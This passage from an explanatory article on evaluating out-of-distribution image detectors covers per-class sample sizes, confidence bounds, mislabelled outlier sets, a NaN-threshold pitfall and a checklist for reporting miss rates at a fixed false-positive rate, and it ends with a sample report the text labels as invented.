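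Reporting each class separately requires enough images of each. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), NINCO has 5,879 images in 64 classes and ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes, which average about 92 and 50 images per class. With no misses, the upper limit on a class's miss rate would be 3.2% with 92 images and 5.8% with 50. For an ImageNet-OOD class of average size, even zero misses can't show that the detector does better than a random score.

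Identifying a class with a very high miss rate takes far fewer images. If the true miss rate of a class were 5%, the detector would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of missing three images out of three.

One can also report the worst class or set, but the worst of many results partly reflects bad luck. If detector T's true miss rate is 2.4% for every set, the worst of its 40 sets will probably have at least six misses in 100. A simple correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by the number of classes or sets. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% in all 64 classes of NINCO then takes 140 images of each class without a miss, rather than the 59 needed for a single class.

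Mislabelled test images can also distort a set's result. *In or Out?* reports that in some popular outlier sets, more than half of the images contain an object from one of the inlier classes. If those images score like other inliers, 5% of them pass the strict threshold, which pulls m towards 5%. With half the set mislabelled, a true m of 20% would be measured as 12.5%, and a true m of zero as 2.5%. Every image in NINCO was checked to avoid this problem.

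### What to report

Anyone who reports the FNR at 95% FPR should state:

- **Positive class:** whether outliers or inliers are positive, preferably with the full definition.
- **Score direction:** whether a higher score means more outlying or more normal.
- **Ties and undefined scores:** whether the detector accepts scores equal to the threshold, the share of inliers it actually rejects, and how many inputs have no valid score.
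- **Sample counts:** the number of inliers used for the threshold, and the number of outliers and misses in each set.
- **Interval:** the confidence level, the method, and whether it includes the error in the threshold.
- **Each outlier set:** a separate result for every set or class, with the worst one named.
- **Conventional FPR95:** the result for the same scores.

Undefined scores can make a broken detector look perfect. In one of Deng's runs, a scaling step divided by zero, so the detector produced no valid scores, and the paper lists the run as undefined. The two lines of Python given earlier would instead return an m of 0%. If even one inlier score is "not a number" (NaN), NumPy returns NaN as the threshold. Every comparison with NaN is false, so the code counts no misses.

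An invented report could read: "Outliers are the positive class, and higher scores are more outlying. The threshold is the 50th lowest of 1,000 inlier scores, and the detector accepts any input that scores at or below it. No scores were tied or undefined. The detector accepted 12 of 1,000 photographs of new classes (1.2%, Wilson 95% interval 0.7–2.1%) and 0 of 1,000 noise images (0%, interval 0–0.4%). The intervals do not account for error in the threshold. Conventional FPR95 was 31% for the photographs and 8% for the noise."
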